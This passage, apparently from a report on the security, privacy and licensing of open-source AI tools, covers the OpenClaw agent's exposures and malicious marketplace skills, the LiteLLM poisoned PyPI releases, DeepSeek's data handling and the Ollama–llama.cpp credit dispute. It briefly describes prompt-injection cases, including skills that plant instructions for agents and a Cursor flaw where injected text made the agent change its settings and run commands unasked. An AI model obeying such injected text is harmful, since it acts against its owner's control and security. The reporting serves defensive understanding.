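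They then classified a random sample of 100 advisories by the part that the AI system played, with some advisories in more than one category:

- Supply-chain risks, which come from outside models, data, tools or libraries, appeared in 44.
- Excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than it needs, appeared in 20.
- Prompt injection appeared in 18.

These figures describe the kinds of flaw that people report, not how common flaws are. To estimate a rate, the researchers would also need to know how many similar packages had no advisory. Even if someone looked up the licences of the 133 packages and found that most were permissive, that might only reflect the popularity of permissive licences among AI developers.

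### A study that could answer the question

A better study would search equally hard for flaws in every tool, whatever its licence or popularity. It could run as follows:

1. List all tools of one kind, such as coding agents, including those with no reported flaws. Record each tool's licence on a fixed date and put tools with two kinds of licence in a separate group.
2. Match tools under different licences that are otherwise similar in programming language, age, size, number of users, recent activity and company backing.
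3. Run the same scanning programs on every tool. Have auditors spend the same number of hours on each, using copies from which someone has removed the licence text.
4. Report the flaws privately to the developers and time how long they take to release a repair.
5. Compare the matched groups on the number of serious flaws and the time to repair.

Step 3 addresses the main weakness of the Maven report by searching equally, and step 4 measures what developers do once they know about a problem.

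Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AgOSS*, show why comparisons of Scorecard totals should match projects on traits such as size and activity. Among 66 software projects used in farming, those written specifically for agriculture had a median total of 3.3, against 5.2 for the general-purpose ones. But the general-purpose projects also had far more contributors, averaging 983 against 17. When the researchers matched 47 of the agricultural projects with outside projects of similar language, size, age and activity, the median difference fell to 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant. They caution that their sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

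A study of licences would need to be larger than Dai and colleagues' study of agents. Suppose developers repair a serious flaw within 30 days in 60% of the tools under one type of licence and 70% under the other. Researchers would need about 360 tools of each type, more than four times the number of agents in that study, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

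The same design would work less well for comparing open tools with closed ones. Companies would have to let the auditors see their code, and those that agreed might be the more careful ones. The auditors could instead test every program from the outside, but they would miss flaws they could find only by reading the code.

Researchers could test whether licences cause differences in security by following projects that change their licence. Popovici mentions Wine, a program for running Windows software on Linux, which moved from a permissive licence to a copyleft one in 2002. Researchers could compare repair times before and after the change with those of similar projects that kept their licences. They would have to exclude projects that changed owners or funding at the same time, since either change could affect security by itself.

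## What two security failures in open AI tools show

No such study of AI tools seems to exist, so much of what people know about their security comes from individual incidents. Two of the best documented happened in early 2026. OpenClaw, an AI agent with public code, spread to many thousands of computers before its developers and users had worked out how to secure it. Two months later, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library used in many AI products, without changing its public source code.

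### OpenClaw's four kinds of failure

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own devices and control through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, change files and send messages in its owner's name. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. Its front page on GitHub shows the MIT License. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars by 26 August 2026 and calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

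One early failure was a flaw in OpenClaw's code. In late January 2026, researchers found that a malicious link could steal the token that gives access to a user's agent, letting an attacker take control of the agent. Keeping OpenClaw off the public internet did not prevent the attack, because the victim's own browser made the connection, according to GitLab's advisory database. The security company depthfirst, which reported the flaw, writes in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* that another person had found it independently and that the developers fixed it quickly. They released the repaired version on 29 January, and the first public account followed on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

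This is roughly how the inspection argument is supposed to work. But Techzine reported that most of the installations researchers could identify were still running older versions without the fix.

The second failure was exposure to the internet. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 publicly reachable installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token for access. By default, OpenClaw accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, and its instructions for remote access were to use an encrypted tunnel. Many owners had evidently made their installations reachable some other way.

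OpenClaw's default settings may be partly responsible for the exposed copies. Its *Security* page states that container images, which are ready-made bundles often used on rented servers, accept outside connections unless the owner changes the setting. The page describes this as deliberate and tells owners to add authentication. Censys found at least 30% of the exposed copies on Alibaba's cloud servers, so some may have come from such images, but it did not record how people had installed them.

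Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, cites a count from the company SecurityScorecard that was well above those published earlier the same day. Counts that change this fast are poor evidence of how many people were in danger.

Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to make an agent both convenient and safe by default. Users complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on what the agent could reach. The same trade-off is behind a dispute over the paper *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they had turned off the safeguards and given the agents broad access. His objection is fair as a point about the safety of a new installation, but it is less reassuring about owners who choose the same settings for convenience.

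The third group of problems came from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons called skills. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent follows with all the access its owner has given it. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by the security company Koi, examined all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, whose skills typically included instructions for users to first install another program, which stole their passwords. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%.

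Users could have read these skills before installing them, and some of the harmful instructions were in plain view. But nobody had to approve a skill before it was published, and a professional-looking description gave users little reason to be suspicious. An investigation by MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, suggests that the most dangerous attacks on such platforms may exploit trust, configuration and the agent's autonomy more than low-level bugs.

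| Failure | Main source | Could reading OpenClaw's code have prevented the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A link that stole the access token | Code | Yes, if someone found the flaw before attackers did and users updated |
| Container images open to outside connections | Defaults | Partly, because the setting is public but owners have to notice it |
| Copies put online carelessly or left without updates | Users | No |
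| Malicious skills | Unvetted marketplace | No, because the harmful instructions were in the skills |

### How the project responded

In February, OpenClaw began sending every published skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. A language model also examines what each skill does. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that scanning would miss some attacks, particularly those written as ordinary instructions to the agent.

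That warning was correct. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing programs. A third hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which made it too large for many scanners. The other two contained no conventional malware: one steered users towards financial products that paid the skill's publisher a commission, and the other drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Another company had publicly described the skill with the oversized file in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May.

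Both Koi and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such attacks, and Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's software among its own products, so their findings are not fully independent. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a lower figure than Koi's 824, although it appeared nine months later. The exact total is uncertain, but the project's decision to scan everything shows that it took the problem seriously.

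Steinberger argues in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the project became safer quickly because it was open. OpenClaw had received 1,309 security reports in under four months, as of 30 April. Its maintainers published 535 as advisories and rejected 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Outsiders therefore found hundreds of real problems, but volunteers, most of whom had other jobs, had to read even more invalid reports to identify them.

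The project also moved features out of its core program to give a compromised library fewer ways to reach users. Steinberger used to make releases alone, but now a second person takes part and scripts control each step. A public programme on OpenClaw's trust site sets a seven-day target for fixing critical flaws and lists signed releases as a goal.

A writer for the security newsletter tl;dr sec found the speed of all this "heartening" and estimated that the people who reported problems had made tens or hundreds of thousands of users safer. Openness probably helped, since anyone could examine the code and propose a repair. But Steinberger also credits NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tencent, which gave the project engineers, money or computing, including full-time maintainers from Tencent. OpenClaw's fame and its use by companies gave all four a reason to help that an obscure agent could not.

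### LiteLLM's poisoned releases

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. It often holds the access keys for all of them, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. Most people install it from PyPI, the Python Package Index.

The attack began with a different tool. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it to the compromise of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, on 19 March 2026. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how they believe the attackers got from there to their users:

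1. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy to check the project. The developers had not pinned Trivy, meaning that they had not fixed the version to use, so the system ran a compromised copy.
2. All the build steps shared one environment, where LiteLLM also kept its long-lived publishing credentials. The scanner could read them, although it had no need to.
3. The attackers stole the credentials and used them on 24 March to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI.

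The two versions contained code that searched a computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. The attackers got in through the scanner that checked for known flaws, and running such a scanner is normally a sign of a careful developer.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. At the company FutureSearch, a plugin had automatically installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 as a dependency. The malicious code then kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated with the help of an AI coding agent. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that the public repository had no release matching the package. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI and the maintainers. The openness of the GitHub discussion helped spread the warning but also let hundreds of automated accounts bury it.

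PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives it as about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI received the uploads and imposed the quarantine itself. According to PyPI, even the first report came 79 minutes after the upload.

People and automated systems downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 in that period, so nearly half of all installations must have fetched the newest version automatically. The number of victims is unknown because one automated system can download a package many times. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, mentions 434,000 affected software pipelines. The figure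 probably covers something broader, since it is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded.

The maintainers replaced their credentials, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. They split the build system into isolated parts and began to pin the tools it uses. They also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the public source and found that all matched. On 30 March they released a new version through the rebuilt system.

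### Why readable source did not protect users

A package is a separate file that someone builds from the source code in the repository and uploads for others to install. PyPI did not require the package to match that source code, so attackers with the right credentials could publish a package containing code that had never been in the repository.

Reading all of LiteLLM's source on GitHub that morning would have revealed nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, which promotes a competing library, makes this point and recommends comparing important packages with their source. People who installed LiteLLM directly from the repository were safe, and so were users of its official Docker image, because the developers had pinned the image's package versions.

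Several measures can narrow the gap between source and package, but they check different things:

| Measure | What it checks | Would it have stopped the LiteLLM attack? | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock file with hashes | The package is identical to one the user chose earlier | Yes, for users who had locked a clean version | A package that was already malicious when the user chose it |
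| Waiting period | The release is at least, say, three days old | Yes, because PyPI quarantined it within hours | Malware that nobody finds during the wait |
| Signature | Someone with the developer's signing key approved this exact file | Only if the key was out of the attackers' reach and users checked | Malicious code that the key holder signs |
| Attestation | Which repository and build process published the file | Yes, if LiteLLM had already used attestations and users checked | An attack on the source or the build process itself |
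| Reproducible build | Independent builders get an identical file from the public source | Yes, if someone rebuilt the package before others installed it | Malicious code in the source |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A signature ties that fingerprint to a key, but it does not show that the file came from the public source code. If LiteLLM had kept its signing key with its publishing credentials, the attackers could have signed the malware too.

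Attestations come closer to solving the problem. PyPI offers them with Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived credentials with short-lived ones tied to a particular build process. A user can then notice that a new release did not come from the usual process. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers and now signs its Docker images.

Reproducible builds give the strongest link between a package and its source. The developer removes anything that makes two builds differ, such as the time of day, so that outsiders can rebuild the package and compare its fingerprint with the published one. They need the source to do this, so the check is one of the clearer security benefits of open code, provided that somebody does it.

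PyPI also recommends the waiting period, which is much easier for ordinary developers to adopt. Waiting can delay urgent repairs as well as malware, so some update tools make an exception for security fixes. It also relies on other people to install new releases first, or at least to scan them.

### A comparable flaw in Cursor

Cursor is a proprietary code editor with a built-in AI agent. It is based on the code of Microsoft's VS Code, whose MIT license permits closed derivatives. In July 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, reported a flaw in the agent, later catalogued as CVE-2025-54135. A prompt injection, for example in a chat message, could make the agent change one of its own settings files and run the attacker's commands without asking the user.

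Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to the company on 7 July. The developers had a fix the next day and released it to users in late July. Aim Labs published its findings on 1 August.

| | OpenClaw's token flaw | LiteLLM's poisoned releases | Cursor's agent flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who discovered it | Two outsiders, independently | A user whose machine crashed | Outside researchers |
| Disclosure | Private report, public account after the repair | Public warning the same day | Private report, public account after the repair |
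| Repair | New version within days | Quarantine in about two and a half hours, new version after six days | Written in a day, released about three weeks later |
| What public source added | Outsiders could inspect the code and the repair | A clean copy to compare with the package | Not available for Cursor's own code |

OpenClaw and Cursor handled disclosure in much the same way, despite their different licences. Outsiders found the Cursor flaw even though the company had not published its code. OpenClaw's users got a fix sooner, but that may be because of the projects' release schedules or the difficulty of the fix. A skilled user could read OpenClaw's code change to check whether it fixed the problem, while Cursor's users had to rely on the company and on researchers who tested the new version.

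The LiteLLM attack used stolen publishing credentials, so it could also have happened to a proprietary product. In that case, investigators outside the company would have had no public source to compare with the malicious version.

These three cases cannot establish whether open AI tools are safer than closed ones. They are well documented because something went wrong and outsiders noticed. If Cursor's staff had found a flaw and quietly fixed it, there would be no public case to compare. Developers rarely leave a public record of faults they catch before release, and these incidents do not show how often that happens under either kind of licence.

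## Whether an open licence predicts how user data is handled

A tool that keeps attackers out can still be designed to send its users' text to the developer. Open-source licences have no rules about this, but they may give users some control over it, and the amount depends on where the text goes.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a test is failing.

1. The client, the program on the programmer's machine, takes the question and adds context, such as the open file, earlier messages and the error.
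2. The client may also send telemetry, meaning data about use, to its developer or a third party. Examples are which features people click and how often they accept a suggestion.
3. The client passes the prompt to a model. If the model runs on the same computer, the prompt can stay there. Otherwise the client sends it over the internet to a provider, sometimes through another organisation's server.
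4. The provider runs the model, returns the answer and usually records something about the request in a log.
5. The provider keeps the log for some time. Its staff, contractors or the authorities may be able to read it.
6. The provider may use the text to train a later model.

| Step | What open code or open weights let the user do | What the user still cannot control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering context | See which files the client includes, and change this | Little, if the user builds the client |
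| Telemetry | Find it, switch it off or delete the code for it | What the recipient does with data already sent |
| Running a local model | Disconnect the computer and keep working | Little |
| Running a remote model | Choose another host for the same weights | What that host does with the prompt |
| Keeping logs | Nothing | How long the provider keeps them, who reads them and how well it protects them |
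| Training | Nothing | Whether the provider uses the text |

In the last two steps, the handling of user data depends on the provider's contract, its practices and privacy law. Even a provider that runs only open-source software on its servers can keep every prompt.

### DeepSeek's weights and DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers its models in two ways, with very different consequences for privacy. It released the weights of its R1 model under the MIT License, so anyone with enough hardware can run R1 without an internet connection. Weights are only numbers and cannot contact DeepSeek. The program that runs them could open a connection, and an agent might do so in response to the model's output, but the user chooses which program to run.

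Many people use DeepSeek's app or website because R1, with 671 billion parameters, is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Under the privacy policy that DeepSeek (2026) updated on 10 February, the company collects, processes and stores personal data in China. It keeps what users type for as long as they have an account and may use this text to train its models. *DeepSeek Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026) explains that training on this text is on by default but that users can turn it off.

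DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover apps that other developers build on its platform. Prompts to the same model, with the same licence on its weights, could therefore be handled in three different ways, depending on whether a person runs the model on their own computer, uses DeepSeek's app or uses another company's product.

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including plain-text chat histories and secret keys, and visitors could take full control of it. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025), but did not establish whether anyone else had copied the data first.

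DeepSeek left the database unprotected even though its software, ClickHouse, is open source. People who ran the weights on their own machines were not affected because their chats never reached DeepSeek.

### What regulators did about DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Garante, 2025). The order was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj (2026).

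Italy's antitrust authority separately investigated whether DeepSeek warned users that its answers might be false. It closed the case after the company made binding commitments, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Closing the case did not lift the privacy order.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred user data and prompts without permission when it launched in the country. Downloads stopped for about two months and resumed in April 2025, according to The Star's *DeepSeek on the app market again after freeze* (2025).

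In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to either withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app as illegal content to Apple and Google, which then had to decide whether to block it. In January 2026, Insurance Journal still listed only the request, with no decision by either company.

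The commissioner relied on a rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that personal data must stay as well protected abroad as in the EU. Christakis and Raj question whether some authorities applied the transfer rules correctly, because DeepSeek collects data directly from users rather than receiving it from a company in Europe. DeepSeek also states in its current policy that it "directly" collects data in China, which fits this reading. If Christakis and Raj are right, the legal case against the transfers is weaker, but DeepSeek would still have other duties under the GDPR, such as explaining clearly how it uses personal data.

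DeepSeek cooperated much more readily in South Korea than in Europe, although its model and licence were the same in both places. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to the South Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. They add that the company eventually took meaningful steps in Europe, including appointing a legal representative in late May 2025. The licence cannot explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that pressure from regulators affected how DeepSeek treated users' data.

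In the most recent action, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they already had. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

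The order extends to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which might include a service that an American company provides by running the open weights on its own servers. The department's main concern, that prompts could reach the Chinese authorities, would not apply to such a service or to someone running the weights offline. But the department also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and this concern might still apply in both cases.

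### A privacy scorecard for five proprietary assistants

Developers other than DeepSeek also commonly train on users' text by default. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) compared five proprietary coding assistants and found that four did so in their free or consumer versions unless users opted out.

In mid-2025, AL-Maamari collected privacy policies and terms of use, contracts for business customers, technical documentation, and outside evidence such as audits and fines. Each assistant was scored 0 (failed), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met) on each of 14 criteria. Two outside experts had already divided 100 points among three groups of criteria according to the risk to users' privacy.

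| Group | Examples of criteria | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safeguards | Encryption, removing passwords from prompts, outside audits | 42.5 |
| Data governance and legal compliance | Consent to training, where data are stored | 32.5 |
| Transparency and user control | Clear retention periods, details of telemetry | 25.0 |

Google Gemini came first with 89.25 points out of 100. Anthropic's Claude scored 81.88, GitHub Copilot 78.75, Amazon Q Developer 72.38 and OpenAI's GPT models 68.

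The total score does not show some differences that users may care about. Consent to training is one of five criteria in its group, so a full score on it adds only 6.5 points. Gemini could therefore rank first even though it trained on consumers' code by default, while Claude, the only assistant that asked for permission beforehand, ranked second. Small gaps, such as Claude's lead of about 3.1 points over Copilot, also mean little, because moving up one step on a single transparency criterion adds that much (25 points divided by four criteria with two steps each).

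Some of the individual findings are more useful than the ranking. Four of the five assistants relied on users to keep passwords and access keys out of their prompts. Business customers often got better terms, including promises not to keep prompts or train on them, so two people using the same assistant could have very different protection. AL-Maamari also found that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep data it had promised to delete.

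The finding about Claude soon went out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms and asked users for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions, with the setting on by default. Its business terms did not change in this way.

AL-Maamari scored what companies said in documents and did not test their systems. The study also left out open-source assistants, so it cannot show whether they handle user data better.

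### Defaults in eight tools

The tools below include programs that run models locally, coding assistants and two proprietary services. This sample shows how widely practices can vary, but not how common each one is. The entries describe 2025 versions, except for DeepSeek's 2026 policy. Developers can change their defaults with any update.

| Tool | Licence | What it sends by default | Does the developer collect data? | Are prompts or code included? |
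| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollama (runs models locally) | MIT | Checks for updates | Not from chats with local models | Only if the user picks a cloud model |
| Open WebUI (chat interface) | Custom, based on BSD | Prompts, to whichever model the user connects | No | No |
| opencode (coding agent) | MIT | Prompts and code, to the chosen model | Opt-in, when the user shares a session | Yes, in shared sessions |
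| Continue (coding assistant) | Apache-2.0 | Prompts and code, to the chosen model; usage statistics, to the developer | Opt-out | No |
| Gradio (library for AI demos) | Apache-2.0 | Usage statistics | Opt-out | No |
| Copilot Arena (coding assistant) | Released as open source | Code, to its own servers and model providers | Opt-out | Yes |
| DeepSeek app | Proprietary app; MIT for R1's weights | Prompts, to DeepSeek | Yes, with an opt-out for training | Yes |
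| GitHub Copilot | Proprietary service | Prompts and code, to GitHub | Yes, with an opt-out for training in consumer versions | Yes |

Tools with opt-out telemetry can collect very different data. Continue's statistics include the model's name and whether the user accepted a suggestion, but not the suggested code, while Copilot Arena collected the code itself. A user who checks only whether a tool has telemetry would miss this difference.

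Copilot Arena is the clearest case in the table of an open tool that collects sensitive data by default. This extension for the VS Code editor, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, shows programmers suggestions from two models and records which one they choose. In return, they get free access to the models. Chi, Chen and colleagues report in *Copilot Arena* (2025) that 1,642 people used the extension over three months.

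According to the user instructions, the extension sends the code in the current file to the researchers' servers and to model providers, and users cannot change this. By default, the researchers also keep the code for their study. Users can limit this to debugging or turn off logging. To have stored data deleted, they need an account and must email one of the maintainers.

Chi and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board, advised people with sensitive code to opt out, and published only a small set of examples that two of them had checked by hand. They collected code to study how people use coding models. In this case, the tool's purpose was a much better guide to its data collection than its licence.

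Since April 2025, Open WebUI's licence has restricted the removal of its name and logo from larger installations, which makes the licence less permissive than those of Continue and Gradio. Yet according to its documentation, Open WebUI sends users' data nowhere unless they connect an outside model or choose to share something. One example cannot establish a pattern, but ranking these tools by how permissive their licences are would not give the same order as ranking them by privacy.

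A tool that runs models locally can also add remote ones later. Ollama became popular as a way to run models at home, and in 2025 it added models that run on its own servers. People can use both through the same program, so someone who chose Ollama for privacy needs to check where the model they have selected runs.

### The free-software objection to servers

Stallman objects to more than telemetry in remote services. He also objects to people using someone else's server for computing they could do with their own copy of a program, which he calls "service as a software substitute". Translating a private letter on a company's website is an example. Sending an email or publishing an article is not, because these activities inherently involve other people.

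The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should control the programs that do their own computing.
2. When a server does that computing, its operator controls the program and can change it at any time.
3. Users have to send their data to the server to get a result, so the operator receives them without needing any hidden spying feature.
4. Publishing the server's source code does not solve this. It helps people who want to set up their own server, but the users of the original one still have no control over it.

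Asking a hosted language model to edit a letter or repair a program fits this description well. Stallman advises people to refuse such services and run free software on their own machines.

The main practical objection is that few people own hardware that can run the largest models, whereas almost any computer can run a word processor. Small models have made the advice easier to follow, but people who need the best results may have to accept lower quality or spend a lot of money. Another objection is that the argument concerns control, so it applies equally to careful and careless operators. A company that deletes every prompt immediately still offers a service as a software substitute. The argument is therefore little help to people who accept using a server and want to know which company to trust.

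### What the Affero GPL requires

The Free Software Foundation published version 3 of the GNU Affero GPL (AGPL) in 2007, partly to cover software run on servers. It extends the GPL's source-sharing requirement to companies that let people use a modified program over a network.

This could sometimes help with privacy. Suppose a company changes an AGPL chat server so that it copies every conversation into a marketing database. It would have to offer its users the changed source code, and one of them might notice. But the licence would not forbid the copying, and there are several ways in which users might never find out:

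- The company could run the original program unchanged and record conversations with a separate program placed in front of it.
- It could keep logs by changing a setting, without changing the code.
- It could publish one version and run another, which users would find hard to detect from outside.
- If it owned the copyright in the whole program, it would not need the AGPL's permission and so would not be bound by its conditions.

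A company can comply fully with the AGPL and still keep every prompt. The GNU Project accepts that the licence does not solve the problem of service as a software substitute. The free software movement asks people to avoid such services altogether, which none of its licences can enforce.

### Checking, removing and running offline

Open code is most useful for checking what happens to data on the user's own machine. A programmer can search a client's source code for the addresses it contacts and see what it puts in each message. Network monitoring can reveal some of this for a closed program too, but encryption may hide the contents, and a short test may miss messages that the program sends only after a crash or once a month. The source code shows these rarer cases, provided that it matches the installed program, which it did not in the LiteLLM attack.

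If users dislike how a tool handles their data, they can often change a setting. Gradio and Continue both have one for their usage statistics. When there is no such setting, an open licence allows someone to remove the data-collection code and share the result. The volunteers behind VSCodium, for example, build Microsoft's VS Code editor from its public source code without Microsoft's telemetry, and anyone can download it. Most VSCodium users have probably never read the code, but they benefit from the work of those who have. They still need to check any extensions they add, since an assistant installed in VSCodium can send code to its own developer.

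Running a model offline gives the strongest protection. People who cannot read code can check whether a model runs locally by disconnecting the computer from the internet and asking a question. If the assistant answers, the model is local. This does not rule out telemetry, because the program can store data and send it when the connection returns. Users with very sensitive material can keep the machine offline or permanently block the program with a firewall.

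People who cannot run a large open-weights model on their own hardware can rent a server and run it there, or choose a hosting company whose contract forbids it to keep prompts or train on them. A hospital could use DeepSeek's R1 in this way without sending anything to DeepSeek, but it would need to examine the hosting company's contract, security and legal obligations as carefully as it would for a proprietary model.

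## Whether community norms survive a larger user base

The volunteers behind VSCodium strip Microsoft's telemetry out of VS Code and share the result, though no licence obliges them to. Much of what users gain from open tools depends on habits like this, which programmers developed in fairly small groups. AI tools have brought in many users who have never belonged to such a group.

### Five norms and the nearest licence duties

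A community norm is a shared expectation about conduct that no licence enforces. Someone who breaks one may lose other people's respect or help, but has not broken the law. In the table, "upstream" means the project whose code another project builds on.

| Norm | What people expect | Nearest licence duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crediting upstream work | Name the project where users will see it | MIT and GPL: keep the copyright notices |
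| Returning fixes | Offer improvements to the upstream project in a form it can use | MIT: none. GPL: supply the source code with a changed program |
| Reporting faults usefully | Look for earlier reports, give the version and show how to reproduce the fault | None |
| Helping newcomers | Answer questions and explain how the project works | None |
| Respecting user control | Tell users what they are running, and let them change it or take their files elsewhere | MIT: none. GPL: supply the source code and, in version 3, let owners of consumer devices install changed versions |

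The GPL does not require anyone to follow the second norm, though people often think it does. A company that changes a GPL program and sells it to ten customers can comply by giving the source code to those ten, without ever contacting the original developers.

### What Ollama owed llama.cpp

The first norm led to a long dispute between two MIT-licensed projects, llama.cpp and Ollama. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, in March 2023. According to its original description, quoted in Willison (2026), *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, he "hacked" it together in an evening. Ollama launched later that year and let people download and run a model with one command. Ollama relied on llama.cpp for model support until May 2025, when it introduced its own engine and acknowledged that reliance (Ollama,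 2025).

Critics made two separate complaints. The first, about the licence, was that Ollama's compiled downloads did not include llama.cpp's copyright notice. A user pointed this out on GitHub in early 2024. No maintainer replied for more than 400 days, according to Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a history of the dispute that is openly hostile to Ollama. Ollama's public source code did contain llama.cpp's licence file, so the complaint applied only to the compiled program.

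The MIT License requires its notice to appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Hacker News users debated this wording in May 2025, in a thread copied by frontpage. Ollama's defenders argued that the licence does not mention compiled programs, that no court has ruled on the clause, and that few small projects put notices in their downloads. Others answered that a compiled program is obviously a copy, that large companies spend a lot of money getting these notices right, and that phones and game consoles list them in a menu.

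The critics have the better reading, because the licence covers "all copies" and makes no exception for compiled ones. Many developers ignore the clause, as the permissive-washing audit also found, which makes a lawsuit unlikely but does not change the wording.

The second complaint was about credit. Sleeping Robots writes that Ollama's README, the project's front page on GitHub, did not mention llama.cpp for over a year. After users asked for an acknowledgement in April 2024, one of the founders eventually added a line at the bottom. A later copy of the README still has the line "llama.cpp project founded by Georgi Gerganov."

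Meeting the licence and giving enough credit were separate matters. Ollama could have met the licence by adding a text file of notices, which almost nobody would have opened. A prominent sentence on its website could have satisfied most of its critics even if the downloads still lacked the notice. One commenter in the thread, antirez, thought Ollama should credit Gerganov more actively but saw no serious licensing problem. Another suspected that nobody would have spotted the missing notice if Ollama had given the usual polite credit.

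In Ollama's defence, its team said it spent much of its time fixing and patching llama.cpp to give users a smooth experience. When the team announced its own engine, it thanked the developers of GGML, the lower-level library that both projects use. In the Hacker News discussion *Ollama's new engine for multimodal models* (LorenDB, 2025), Ollama developer Patrick Devine denied copying llama.cpp's code for Google's Gemma 3 model. He said the team had written its version separately, working with Google, and thanked Gerganov for catching some mistakes in it.

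The same discussion covered whether Ollama returns fixes to llama.cpp, which the MIT License does not require. According to Ollama's developer notes, the project generally tries to contribute its changes upstream. One critic could think of no noteworthy contribution. A defender said that much of Ollama's code is in Go, which llama.cpp, a C++ project, cannot simply accept. Others replied that Ollama's developers also write C++. The difference in language is a fair explanation for some features, but not for fixes to the C++ code that the projects share.

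In June 2026 Ollama returned to llama.cpp. The news site PenguinPulse (2026) quotes a note on the test version saying that Ollama would support llama.cpp directly "instead of building on top of GGML". Ollama's announcement of the finished version, *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), mentions llama.cpp in its first sentence and thanks Gerganov and the other maintainers. Ollama therefore credits llama.cpp much better than it did before, although users were still complaining about the credit a month later in the discussion *All Aboard Open Models* (inferhaven).

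Ollama's founders had earlier built Kitematic, a graphical interface for the programming tool Docker, and knew open-source software well, so newcomers' ignorance does not explain this dispute. Sleeping Robots suspects that they wanted to look self-sufficient to investors. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

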